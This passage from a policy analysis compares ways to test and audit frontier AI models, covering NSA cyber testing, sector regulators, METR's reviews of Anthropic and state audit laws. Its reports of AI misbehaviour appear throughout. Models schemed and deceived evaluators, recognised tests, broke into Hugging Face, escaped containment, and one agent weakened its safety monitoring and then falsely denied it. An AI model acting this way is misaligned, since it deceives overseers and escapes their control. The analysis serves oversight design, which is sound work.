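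The other work concerns what developers tell the government. Michael is to develop a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the White House accord, a voluntary pledge that AI executives signed in September. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The leaders did warn companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test.

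Kupor suggested to Curi that the group might end up dividing AI regulation among several federal agencies. Depending on the details, that could recreate the original problem, in which every use of a model has a regulator but no agency is responsible for the model itself.

At a meeting with the task force on 3 December, six of the companies behind the accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) each promised to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They will also announce a timetable for new technical controls, with minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The White House says the controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and make sure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

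AISI's test agents and OpenAI's own models both did this in the summer of 2026, so the companies are at least looking at the right problem. But the closest thing to a federal plan for testing such behaviour now leaves the work to developers and auditors they hire. The pledges are still voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline. The task force's own 120-day period, counted from its first meeting, ends on 12 February 2027.

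### What security agencies do better

The NSA is probably the best-qualified agency in the American government to test AI models for hacking ability. It collects threat intelligence, and its staff include people who have broken into well-defended networks themselves. They can judge whether a model has found a new kind of attack or repeated an old one, which a machine-learning engineer might not be able to tell. AISI has had to get this kind of knowledge from the NCSC.

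Security agencies also have suitable places to run the tests, which matters even more since AISI's containment failure in July. They routinely keep their classified networks separate from the public internet and monitor them for unusual activity.

Apart from its security benefits, a secret benchmark should stay out of models' training data. OpenAI had to build a new test for GPT-6 Astra because it feared the model had trained on material from a public one. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". They can safely share scores, but a developer that saw the tasks could train its next model on them, even by accident.

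### Doubts about leaving it to the NSA

Secrecy makes the NSA's tests better, but it also makes the agency harder to check. If poor elicitation leads the NSA to a wrong result, no outside researcher can repeat the work and find the mistake. AISI's published account of GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks let readers judge how much vague instructions were to blame. If the NSA publishes only a designation, readers have no evidence to examine. Congress can question the agency, though mostly in closed sessions.

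The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related objection that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. No outside party with the technical knowledge to catch errors takes part in either decision. The order requires consultation, but this is a weak safeguard because the people consulted are also government officials, two of them in the White House.

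Some of those agencies are also short-staffed. The Brennan Center reported in June that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and that the latest budget proposal would cut another $700 million. The NSA had mostly escaped cuts but had lost leaders in a political purge the year before. The Treasury understands threats to banks, but the Brennan Center doubts that it has the expertise to lead this work across government. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse.

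CISA's losses may do the most damage after a test is over. The NSA can establish that a model can break into a common type of control system, but CISA is responsible for reaching thousands of small utilities and helping them fix the weakness, which takes a lot of staff.

A more awkward problem is that the NSA may want the ability it is measuring. Its intelligence work benefits from unfixed software flaws. In 2017 hackers leaked EternalBlue, an attack the agency had built around a Microsoft Windows flaw it had kept secret. Within weeks, others used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. The NSA is now involved in a clearinghouse meant to find and fix flaws, while Trump's memorandum calls for the most advanced models to be "broadly available to national security professionals".

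This conflict of interest differs from a developer's. An agency that hopes to use a model's hacking skill has a strong incentive to draw out as much of it as possible, so its measurements may be very good. Afterwards, however, it would be tempted to keep quiet about some of the flaws the model finds, or to favour delaying everyone else's access for longer while its own staff use the model. The body that measures the ability therefore should not decide alone which flaws to disclose or who gets access.

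Putting so much in one place is also risky. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding model details and threat data would themselves attract attackers.

### Research centres as outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the classified benchmark and adding a second opinion from federally funded research and development centres, which are outside organisations that do long-term technical work for a government sponsor. The Defense Department would designate qualified centres as third-party assessors. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal follows the model of FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services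 before the government uses them.

These centres have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on an organisation's functions. This would cost little and let a rural hospital find out whether it had any chance of early access.

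The Federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts. That seems right about money but a little optimistic about time, because the assessor's work with a model would come out of the same 30-day window unless the developer provides access earlier or the assessor works alongside the NSA. Repeating a long cyber test in full would be hard, but checking the method and rerunning a sample of the tasks should be feasible.

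The centres are also only partly independent. They have no obligations to OpenAI or Anthropic, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The Federation treats their working relationships with the agencies as a strength. Those relationships would save considerable time, but they could also make a centre reluctant to tell its sponsor that a designation was wrong. A national laboratory sponsored by the Energy Department would be more independent of the NSA and would still have staff with security clearances.

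Most of the findings would remain classified no matter who did the checking. An assessor could at least report each year how many designations it had reviewed and how often it had disagreed, without revealing anything about the tests.

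## Sector regulators and the limits of their remits

Security agencies know how attackers break into networks but much less about how a patient uses a symptom adviser or how a bank decides to refuse a loan. Sector regulators have spent decades learning these things. An FDA reviewer has seen many promising devices fail in clinics, and a financial supervisor can tell which faults would annoy customers and which could start a run on a bank.

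Sector regulators can also act on what they find. The FDA inspects factories, keeps unsafe devices off the market and can order recalls. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, can impose unlimited fines and withdraw a firm's permission to operate. Companies can challenge these decisions in court, and legislators can summon the officials who made them. AISI has no such powers, and the NSA works mostly in secret. But nearly all of a sector regulator's authority is over the companies that sell or use the regulated product, and those companies rarely built the AI model themselves.

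### A medical device built on someone else's model

Suppose the software firm behind the hospital's symptom adviser asks the FDA for permission to sell it. American law defines a medical device partly by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, concluded that developers generally do not intend foundation models (general-purpose models) for use as devices. The FDA has no authority over a developer that makes no medical claims, even if thousands of clinics depend on its model. It might have authority over a developer that advertised its model for diagnosis, because the legal definition includes components with a medical purpose.

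The symptom adviser does have a medical purpose, so the software firm must satisfy the FDA that the adviser is reasonably safe and effective. A high-risk device needs full premarket approval. A firm with a lower-risk device can usually point to a similar product already on sale, or ask the FDA to classify the device as a new type. In each case the FDA can ask the firm for test results and design details.

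The firm may be unable to answer questions about the model itself. The FDA acknowledged in its briefing that manufacturers may struggle to learn how a developer designed and trained a model, or on what data. The manufacturer is still responsible for the model, as it is for any software it buys. The federal quality rules for devices, in eCFR's *Title 21*, "do not apply to manufacturers of components or parts of finished devices", though they encourage those manufacturers to consider them. The FDA can therefore reject the symptom adviser if the firm cannot explain the model, but it has no routine way to make the developer explain it.

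The threat of rejection gives the FDA some leverage, since a developer that wants medical customers has a reason to help them. The confidential files that the agency proposed in August 2026 would make helping easier. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a developer could take part without becoming legally responsible for any particular device. But a developer with few medical customers could easily decline to take part.

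A developer can also change a model after the FDA has authorised a device that relies on it. For example, an update might alter when the symptom adviser refuses to answer. According to Covington, the FDA has asked whether contracts or technical controls could help manufacturers detect such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible duties for manufacturers, from keeping an internal record of a change to getting the FDA's authorisation first. A device regulation specialist judges in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) that the FDA's ideas for checks before sale fit its existing processes, but that its ideas for monitoring afterwards may require new powers.

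Even with better information about the model, the FDA would have little reason to ask whether it can copy itself. The agency would struggle to justify requiring the software firm to find out whether the underlying model can rent a server, and the firm would probably lack the access to do so.

### A bank and its suppliers

British financial regulators also work mainly through the firms they supervise. The FCA has resisted writing rules specifically for AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA relies on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for ordinary customers, and on a regime that holds named senior managers personally accountable. It can require a bank to explain how an AI loan assistant treats applicants, and can punish the bank, and sometimes an executive, if the explanation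 is poor.

When a new computer platform failed at the British bank TSB in 2018, regulators fined the bank and its former chief information officer, but not the supplier that had built and run the platform. The platform malfunctioned as soon as TSB moved its customers to it, locking many of them out of their accounts. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise the outsourcing properly.

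A 2023 law has since given financial regulators a way to reach suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Regulators can then demand information from that company, require it to test its resilience and give it directions. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated anyone. The House of Commons Treasury Committee complained about this in a report covered by National Technology News' *Regulators failing to protect UK from AI risks in finance, warn MPs*. The Treasury and the regulators rejected the committee's charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on "wait and see" approach* (2026).

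Designating a frontier developer would give financial regulators more direct power over it than the FDA has, but the law concerns the services a supplier provides to finance. Regulators could reasonably ask whether the model would stay available during a cyber attack. They might argue that a self-copying model also threatens those services, but this would stretch a law written mainly to address cloud computing failures. A 1962 law gives American bank examiners a similar power to examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and that power also concerns the services provided.

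Regulators that supervise one firm at a time can also miss dangers that firms create together. If twenty banks used agents built on the same model, all twenty might sell the same assets on the same morning, even if each bank's own tests had found no problem. In a review, Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, urged British regulators to consider whether they need greater powers over such harms (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK watchdogs should assess AI powers gap, financial regulator told in review*).

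### Britain's bet on existing regulators

Britain has relied on sector regulators more deliberately than most countries. In a March 2023 white paper, Rishi Sunak's government proposed five principles for AI, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Existing regulators would apply these within their own remits, without a new law or a new regulator. The government later asked the regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. According to Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution*, the Labour government elected that summer has broadly kept the regulator-led approach.

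In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI. An even split among 13 would have given each regulator about £770,000, enough to employ five specialists for a year if each specialist cost £150,000 in pay and overheads. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee called the sum clearly insufficient.

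Regulators' resources vary widely. At a February 2026 hearing, a director of the communications regulator Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it had about 60 experts in AI and machine learning (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would investigate a biased hiring system, had an annual budget of £17.1 million, the same as in 2012, which its chair described as a 35% cut over ten years. She added that the government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before its spending review but had never done so with the commission.

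More money would not have given the regulators the powers they lacked. Ofcom's director explained that its authority over AI applies at the "deployment and use-case level", and none of the three regulators at the hearing could approve or refuse a new AI product before its release. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, comes closest to having power over developers. Its remit covers personal data anywhere in the economy, including personal data used to train a model, and a recent law lets it demand technical reports at a company's expense. But a model can learn to hack from material that contains no personal data, and the ICO's witness accepted that there were open questions about who should regulate foundation models.

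The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is Britain's main attempt to join these remits. Ofcom, the ICO and the competition regulator founded it in 2020, and the FCA joined the next year. Its members share research and have run a trial advice service for companies whose products fall under more than one of them. According to IT Brief UK, all four have been developing, testing or using generative AI tools in their own work, and they have worked together on how to test such tools before wider use. This gives their staff useful experience, although checking an office assistant is far easier than measuring whether a frontier model can break into a network. The forum has no legal powers of its own, so it cannot demand a self-copying test if none of its members may do so.

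Reviews in 2026 were mostly critical. HFW's *AI in financial services* quotes the Treasury Committee's finding that firms had "little practical clarity" about how existing rules applied to AI. A national commission on AI in healthcare received 761 responses to a call for evidence, and 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People with complaints are more likely to answer such a call, but the commission also found that many manufacturers place their own AI products in the lowest risk class for medical devices, which leaves the regulator with little understanding of the risks.

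In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that many regulators handle some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, and that developers can too easily pass liability to the often smaller organisations that use their systems. The committee wanted an AI law with duties on everyone in the supply chain and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). Ministers want an international agreement first, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported in December, so existing regulators will probably have to manage with roughly their present powers for some time.

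### Thirteen testing teams or one

If Britain nevertheless told all 13 regulators to test frontier models for the four cross-sector capabilities, a team of 20 specialists at each would be small, given that AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The alternative would be one shared team of 60, with three specialists in each regulator to apply its results. The staffing figures for the two options are invented, and each specialist again costs £150,000 a year.

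| | Separate teams | One shared team |
|---|---|---|
| Model testers | 260 | 60 |
| Specialists applying the results | Part of each team | 39 |
| Yearly cost of staff | £39 million | About £15 million |
| Secure testing sites | 13 | 1 |

The separate teams would cost more than twice as much, even excluding computing power and secure networks. The government's £10 million would have covered their staff for about three months. At the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a team of 20 would take up more than a sixth of the budget.

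Most of the extra money would pay for duplicate work, because a model's ability to copy itself to another machine does not depend on the sector in which it is tested. Developers would have to give 13 organisations access to versions without safeguards, and each organisation would be another place from which a model could leak or escape. Britain might also fail to find 260 qualified people. AISI has attracted talented staff despite paying less than industry, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, but the 13 regulators would be competing with AISI and each other for staff.

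A shared team also has two drawbacks. If it elicits a model's abilities badly, every regulator receives the same wrong answer, and a small regulator may wait a long time for the tests it wants. A second team that repeated a sample of the work would mostly solve the first problem and cost much less than 12 more teams. To address the second, each regulator needs a few people who can request particular tests and understand the results. AISI has also released some of its evaluation tools, which a regulator could adapt for its own industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI and regulators to do similar work together.

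### How America divided up biotechnology

The United States faced a similar choice about genetic engineering. By the mid-1980s scientists could move genes between species, and the Reagan administration had to decide who should check the resulting organisms. In June 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws and created no new regulator. The policy was based on the idea that agencies should judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, regardless of how it was made.

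Three agencies divided the work:

- The FDA took food and medicines, under the same law it applies to medical devices.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took pesticides, later including those that a plant produces in its own tissue, and some engineered microbes.
- The Department of Agriculture (USDA) took plants, under laws meant to keep out plant pests, which are organisms that damage or cause disease in plants.

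A maize plant engineered to make its own insecticide could therefore go to all three agencies. The USDA would consider whether the plant might act as a plant pest, the EPA whether the insecticide endangered people or wildlife, and the FDA whether the maize was safe to eat. This arrangement started quickly and used people who already understood farming and food. It has worked reasonably well for the crops Americans eat. A 2016 review by the National Academies found no substantiated evidence that engineered crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventional ones.

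The USDA's authority was the weak point. Its 1987 rules generally covered an engineered plant only if a listed plant pest had supplied some of the DNA or helped to insert it, which had little to do with how dangerous the finished plant was. Almost every early engineered crop met this condition, because scientists usually inserted genes with a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, and often used a piece of DNA from a plant virus to switch those genes on.

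Scotts Miracle-Gro, a lawn-care company, avoided USDA regulation of a Kentucky bluegrass it had engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. It took the new DNA from other plants and shot it into the grass cells with a gene gun, so no plant pest was involved. In 2010 the company asked the USDA to confirm that its rules for engineered plants therefore did not apply, and in July 2011 the department agreed. The EPA regulated the weedkiller but not a plant that tolerated it, and the FDA's food rules had little bearing on lawn grass.

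In response to a petition, the USDA considered whether the grass was a noxious weed and decided that the risk did not justify federal controls. That may well have been right, but Scotts could now grow the grass outdoors without the permits and safeguards that the department's rules for engineered plants would have required. Such precautions mattered because an earlier herbicide-tolerant grass from Scotts had spread from field trials in Oregon in 2003, and the company agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty in 2007.

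The USDA did not thoroughly revise its rules until 2020, when it began to look more at a plant's traits. A federal court struck down the new version in December 2024, which brought the old rules back. Governments that apply old laws to a new technology evidently cannot count on fixing the gaps quickly.

The FDA's reliance on intended use creates a similar gap for AI. Scotts had to change how it made a plant to avoid the USDA's rules, whereas a model developer only has to avoid making medical claims. The gap is also wider for AI, because no sector regulator's existing law reliably covers autonomous replication, even in obvious cases, while the USDA's rules covered most engineered plants for years before the bluegrass fell outside them. Grass also spreads slowly enough for people to find it and pull up much of it, but that approach would work poorly against a model copying itself between servers.

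### What testing within a sector can add

Sector regulators' own tests are still useful. A general test might show that a model can deceive people, but not whether a deceptive answer would fool a pharmacist or only a patient. The FDA has asked whether patient-facing products carry greater risks, because patients may be less able to spot a mistake. It is also concerned about chatbots that start with general information and become more directive as a conversation goes on. The Treasury Committee wanted AI-specific stress tests to check whether the financial system could withstand a market shock caused by automated systems.

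Sector regulators may have an advantage when a model can recognise tests. The FDA is considering "shadow deployment", in which a device works on real cases in a live clinic but has no effect on patients' care. The model therefore sees real cases, whereas a general tester has to imitate ordinary use. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on the British medicines regulator's trial scheme for AI devices, found that controlled testing alone does not sufficiently replicate how a device performs in the real world, and recommended monitoring after sale as well. Shadow deployment would not catch a model that behaves well in clinics and badly elsewhere, but a medical regulator mainly needs to know about clinics.

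These tests are also more useful when somebody has already examined the model. For example, if AISI told the FCA that a model sometimes underperforms on purpose, the FCA could tell banks not to rely on the model's test scores alone.

Tests within a sector come too late for some of the worst hazards. By the time a device manufacturer brings a product to the FDA, the model's developer has usually trained it, used it internally and released it. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in Britain's safety framework, including weak controls on training and on developers' internal use of models before release. Giving sector regulators more staff would not strengthen those controls. OpenAI's models were not part of any medical or financial product when they broke into Hugging Face, so an FDA ban on every device built on them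 would not have prevented the break-in.

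## Independent evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators can examine a model at a stage that sector regulators rarely see. In October 2026 Anthropic brought six people from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, into its offices and gave them company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Evaluators in that position could learn that a model was dangerous before it had any customers. But Anthropic invited them and can ask them to leave.

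### Three different services

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely for several kinds of outside work. One is testing a model to find out what it can do or how often it misbehaves. METR tests how well models handle long tasks and AI research, SecureBio tests their knowledge of biology, and Apollo Research specialises in testing for deception. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against using that version even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and released a later version after more training.

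Independent evaluators also review developers' safety arguments, judging whether the evidence supports a company's case that its model is safe enough. METR has done this for Anthropic since October 2025, when the company released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and one by METR.

A compliance audit is narrower. The auditor checks whether a company followed a rule or its own policy. Anthropic's yearly outside review of its procedures is an early example.

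| | Testing a model | Reviewing a safety argument | Auditing compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | What the model can do, or tends to do | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion | Whether the developer followed a rule |
| Who does it | METR, Apollo, SecureBio and others | Mostly METR | Firms that developers hire |
| Who pays | Donors, or the developer | Donors, in METR's case | The developer |
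| Who grants access | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who controls publication | Often the developer, through its system card | METR, though Anthropic can redact | Usually the developer |

METR is funded by donations. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. Apollo is funded by both grants and commercial work.

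A good result from one service is weak evidence of a good result from the others. A developer could follow its policy fully and still release a model that can copy itself, because the policy did not cover copying. Another developer could skip a required test on a model that turns out to be harmless.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public record of what an outsider can learn from a developer's safety argument. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic made eight claims about misalignment in the models it had in mid-July. One was that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Several concerned the models' inclinations. For example, Anthropic considered it very unlikely that a model had severe misalignment throughout its behaviour that no one had noticed. Others concerned safeguards, such as the monitoring of the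 company's internal agents. The last two were that Anthropic had considered the right threats and that there was little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

An argument like this has several layers. Even if a model is misaligned, it may lack the skill to do serious damage, and if it has the skill, monitoring may catch it. One layer's failure matters less when more of the others hold.

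METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic saw the draft, METR made some small changes to the wording and method but did not change its conclusions.

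METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to align the models.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

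Reassurance based on models' limited abilities does not last long, because developers are working hard to remove those limits. When METR published, the mid-July models were three months old, and Anthropic had already given some customers access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR's agreement did not cover.

METR had been in a similar position before. In March, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the company's assessment of its alignment (METR, 2026). In May, METR agreed that there was very little risk of the same model automating research and causing a catastrophe, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Part of that evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would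 probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and there was no public sign that the model had automated a key field.

So METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the reasoning behind them. This is reassuring about the models of early and mid-2026 but less so about the method, because a weak report that correctly finds a model safe might look much the same as one that wrongly clears a dangerous model. The reviews still have practical value. METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report in response to its criticism, and a miscounted survey answer is the sort of error that colleagues under deadline miss.

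### More access, less published evidence

The terms improved on 15 October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team would have employee-like access and would publish its own results. The company also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it for money. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic could no longer veto what METR published. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may disclose that information was redacted and whether any finding depended on it.

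METR used this access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, but METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk. The October review, which was much less deep, had appeared in full.

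The redactions matter because METR's judgement differed from Anthropic's public one. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement is consistent with that figure, but the public would have known less if no outsider had read both versions.

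In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She says this would let rival companies learn from each other's methods, scientists with no stake in the industry join the debate, and readers tell tough evaluators from friendly ones. METR's November assessment fell well short of this transparency, through no obvious fault of METR's.

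Some secrecy is reasonable. If METR had published exactly how Anthropic speeds up its research, other developers might have copied it, which would have done little for safety. But the company that benefits from a redaction should not be the only one to decide on it. A government reader with the right clearance could compare the redacted and unredacted versions and report whether the cuts were fair.

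METR also assessed several companies at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR set open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's infrastructure, and plotted past incidents by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) favoured regular assessments of a whole company over checks at each release. That makes sense for deception and hacking, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

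### Two ways to divide the work

The evidence from METR shows that a private organisation can do useful work inside a developer. It does not settle which tests should be private. Merlin Stein and colleagues looked for an answer in other industries. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, they compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, radio devices, companies' annual reports and the cyber security of nuclear power plants. From these they drew a procedure with three steps:

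1. Decide whether the audit is critical. An audit is critical if the risk is severe or poorly understood, if checking is difficult, or if the auditor must handle sensitive information. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms.
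3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths match the first two answers.

Governments run much of the auditing in nuclear cyber security and aviation, where mistakes can be catastrophic. They leave most checks on radio devices to private parties, because the devices are numerous and each can do relatively little harm. Stein and colleagues would have public bodies run the most intrusive tests of AI models, which involve looking inside the model or using extensive tools to draw out its abilities. They would let a private market, under public supervision, handle simple benchmarks and audits of a company's governance and security.

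The study covers only nine cases, and some of its measurements are crude, such as using the number of news search results to measure public concern. A more serious weakness is that it records who audits what but does not measure which regimes work well. Heavy public involvement in aviation, for example, did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, mostly at Oxford, approach the matter from the design of tests in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* They describe four ways to get a test built:

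- A government builds it.
- A government works with a contractor.
- An outside organisation builds it with a grant.
- The AI company builds it.

The nine criteria, such as skill and incentives, narrow the choice first to evaluators able to build the test and then to those who are suitable.

The two frameworks can be tried on cyber-offence and deception. The entries below apply their criteria to the evidence from 2026.

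| | Cyber-offence | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Is the audit critical? | Yes: severe harm, and results that could help attackers | Yes: poorly understood, with no standard test |
| Who has the means? | Security agencies and AISI; few models to test | Developers, AISI and a few non-profits |
| Stein's answer | A public body | A public body, using specialists it appoints |
| Who is able to build the test? | People with clearance and knowledge of real attacks | People with close access to models and rare research skills |
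| Who is suitable? | Government, perhaps with a cleared contractor | Not the developer alone, because of its incentives |
| Oxford answer | Government-led | An outside organisation with a grant and the developer's help |

Most of the skills and secrets needed to evaluate AI for cyber-offence are in government. A private tester would need so many clearances and secure rooms that it would end up resembling a government agency or a federally funded research centre.

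The two approaches differ on deception, though less than the table suggests. Stein and colleagues care most about who judges the result, while the ability to invent a good test matters most under the Oxford criteria. A sensible arrangement would let Apollo or METR design new tests with grant money and have a public body choose who runs them and interpret the results. Deception research changes so fast that a government writing all its own tests would probably fall behind.

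Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing a method, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. In METR's October review, Anthropic had chosen the method and collected the evidence, and METR judged it, so METR could find gaps but could not fill them by running a better test. Its work in November covered more of the audit.

### State laws move towards audits

No American law yet requires developers to undergo an outside check of this kind, but three state laws are getting closer. California tried first. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

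SB 53, which Newsom did sign, relies on disclosure and has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they need not use any. SB 53 partly addresses the capabilities that sector regulators miss. Its definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control, and developers may have to report a model that deceives them to evade their monitoring.

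New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state has also created an office to oversee these developers inside its Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Disclosing documents to an office whose staff read them is more useful than posting them on a website, but the developer still produces the evidence.

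In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
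| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Similar duty |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

Annual audits are slow compared with the pace at which AI companies release models. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. An auditor who arrived at the end of the year would have been too late to stop any of these releases, but might still have found that the company had cut corners on all four.

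### What an auditor can verify

An auditor needs a rule to compare a company's conduct with. Under laws built on published frameworks, the developer writes most of that rule.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to run a set of hacking tests on every major model before release, to hold back any model that crosses its critical threshold until safeguards are ready, and to have a named executive sign the decision. An auditor could check whether:

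- staff ran the tests, on the version the company released and before the date it released it;
- the published scores match the logs;
- the executive saw the bad results as well as the good ones;
- the safeguards described in the framework were switched on;
- the company reported its incidents in time.

Auditors can usefully check whether a company did what it promised. OpenAI's staff had not monitored every training run before the Hugging Face break-in, and an auditor with the logs could have compared the monitoring with the company's promises. These audits need fewer people with rare skills than testing does, because accountants and security auditors already do similar work elsewhere.

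An auditor who checks a developer against the developer's own framework cannot tell from it whether a threshold is in the right place. The developer also decides how hard to try to elicit the model's abilities, which risks to include and how much remaining risk to accept. An audit of Anthropic against its Responsible Scaling Policy alone would barely cover hacking, because that policy has no threshold for it. The separate documents for complying with state law cover more risks, but Anthropic and OpenAI wrote those too. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra despite its dishonesty, an auditor using the 2025 Preparedness Framework would have had no broken threshold to report.

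The developer is also the first to judge which incidents are serious enough to report. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had weakened its safety monitoring and falsely denied doing so. Whether California's law covers such a case depends partly on whether the agent's behaviour raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the company is the first to decide that.

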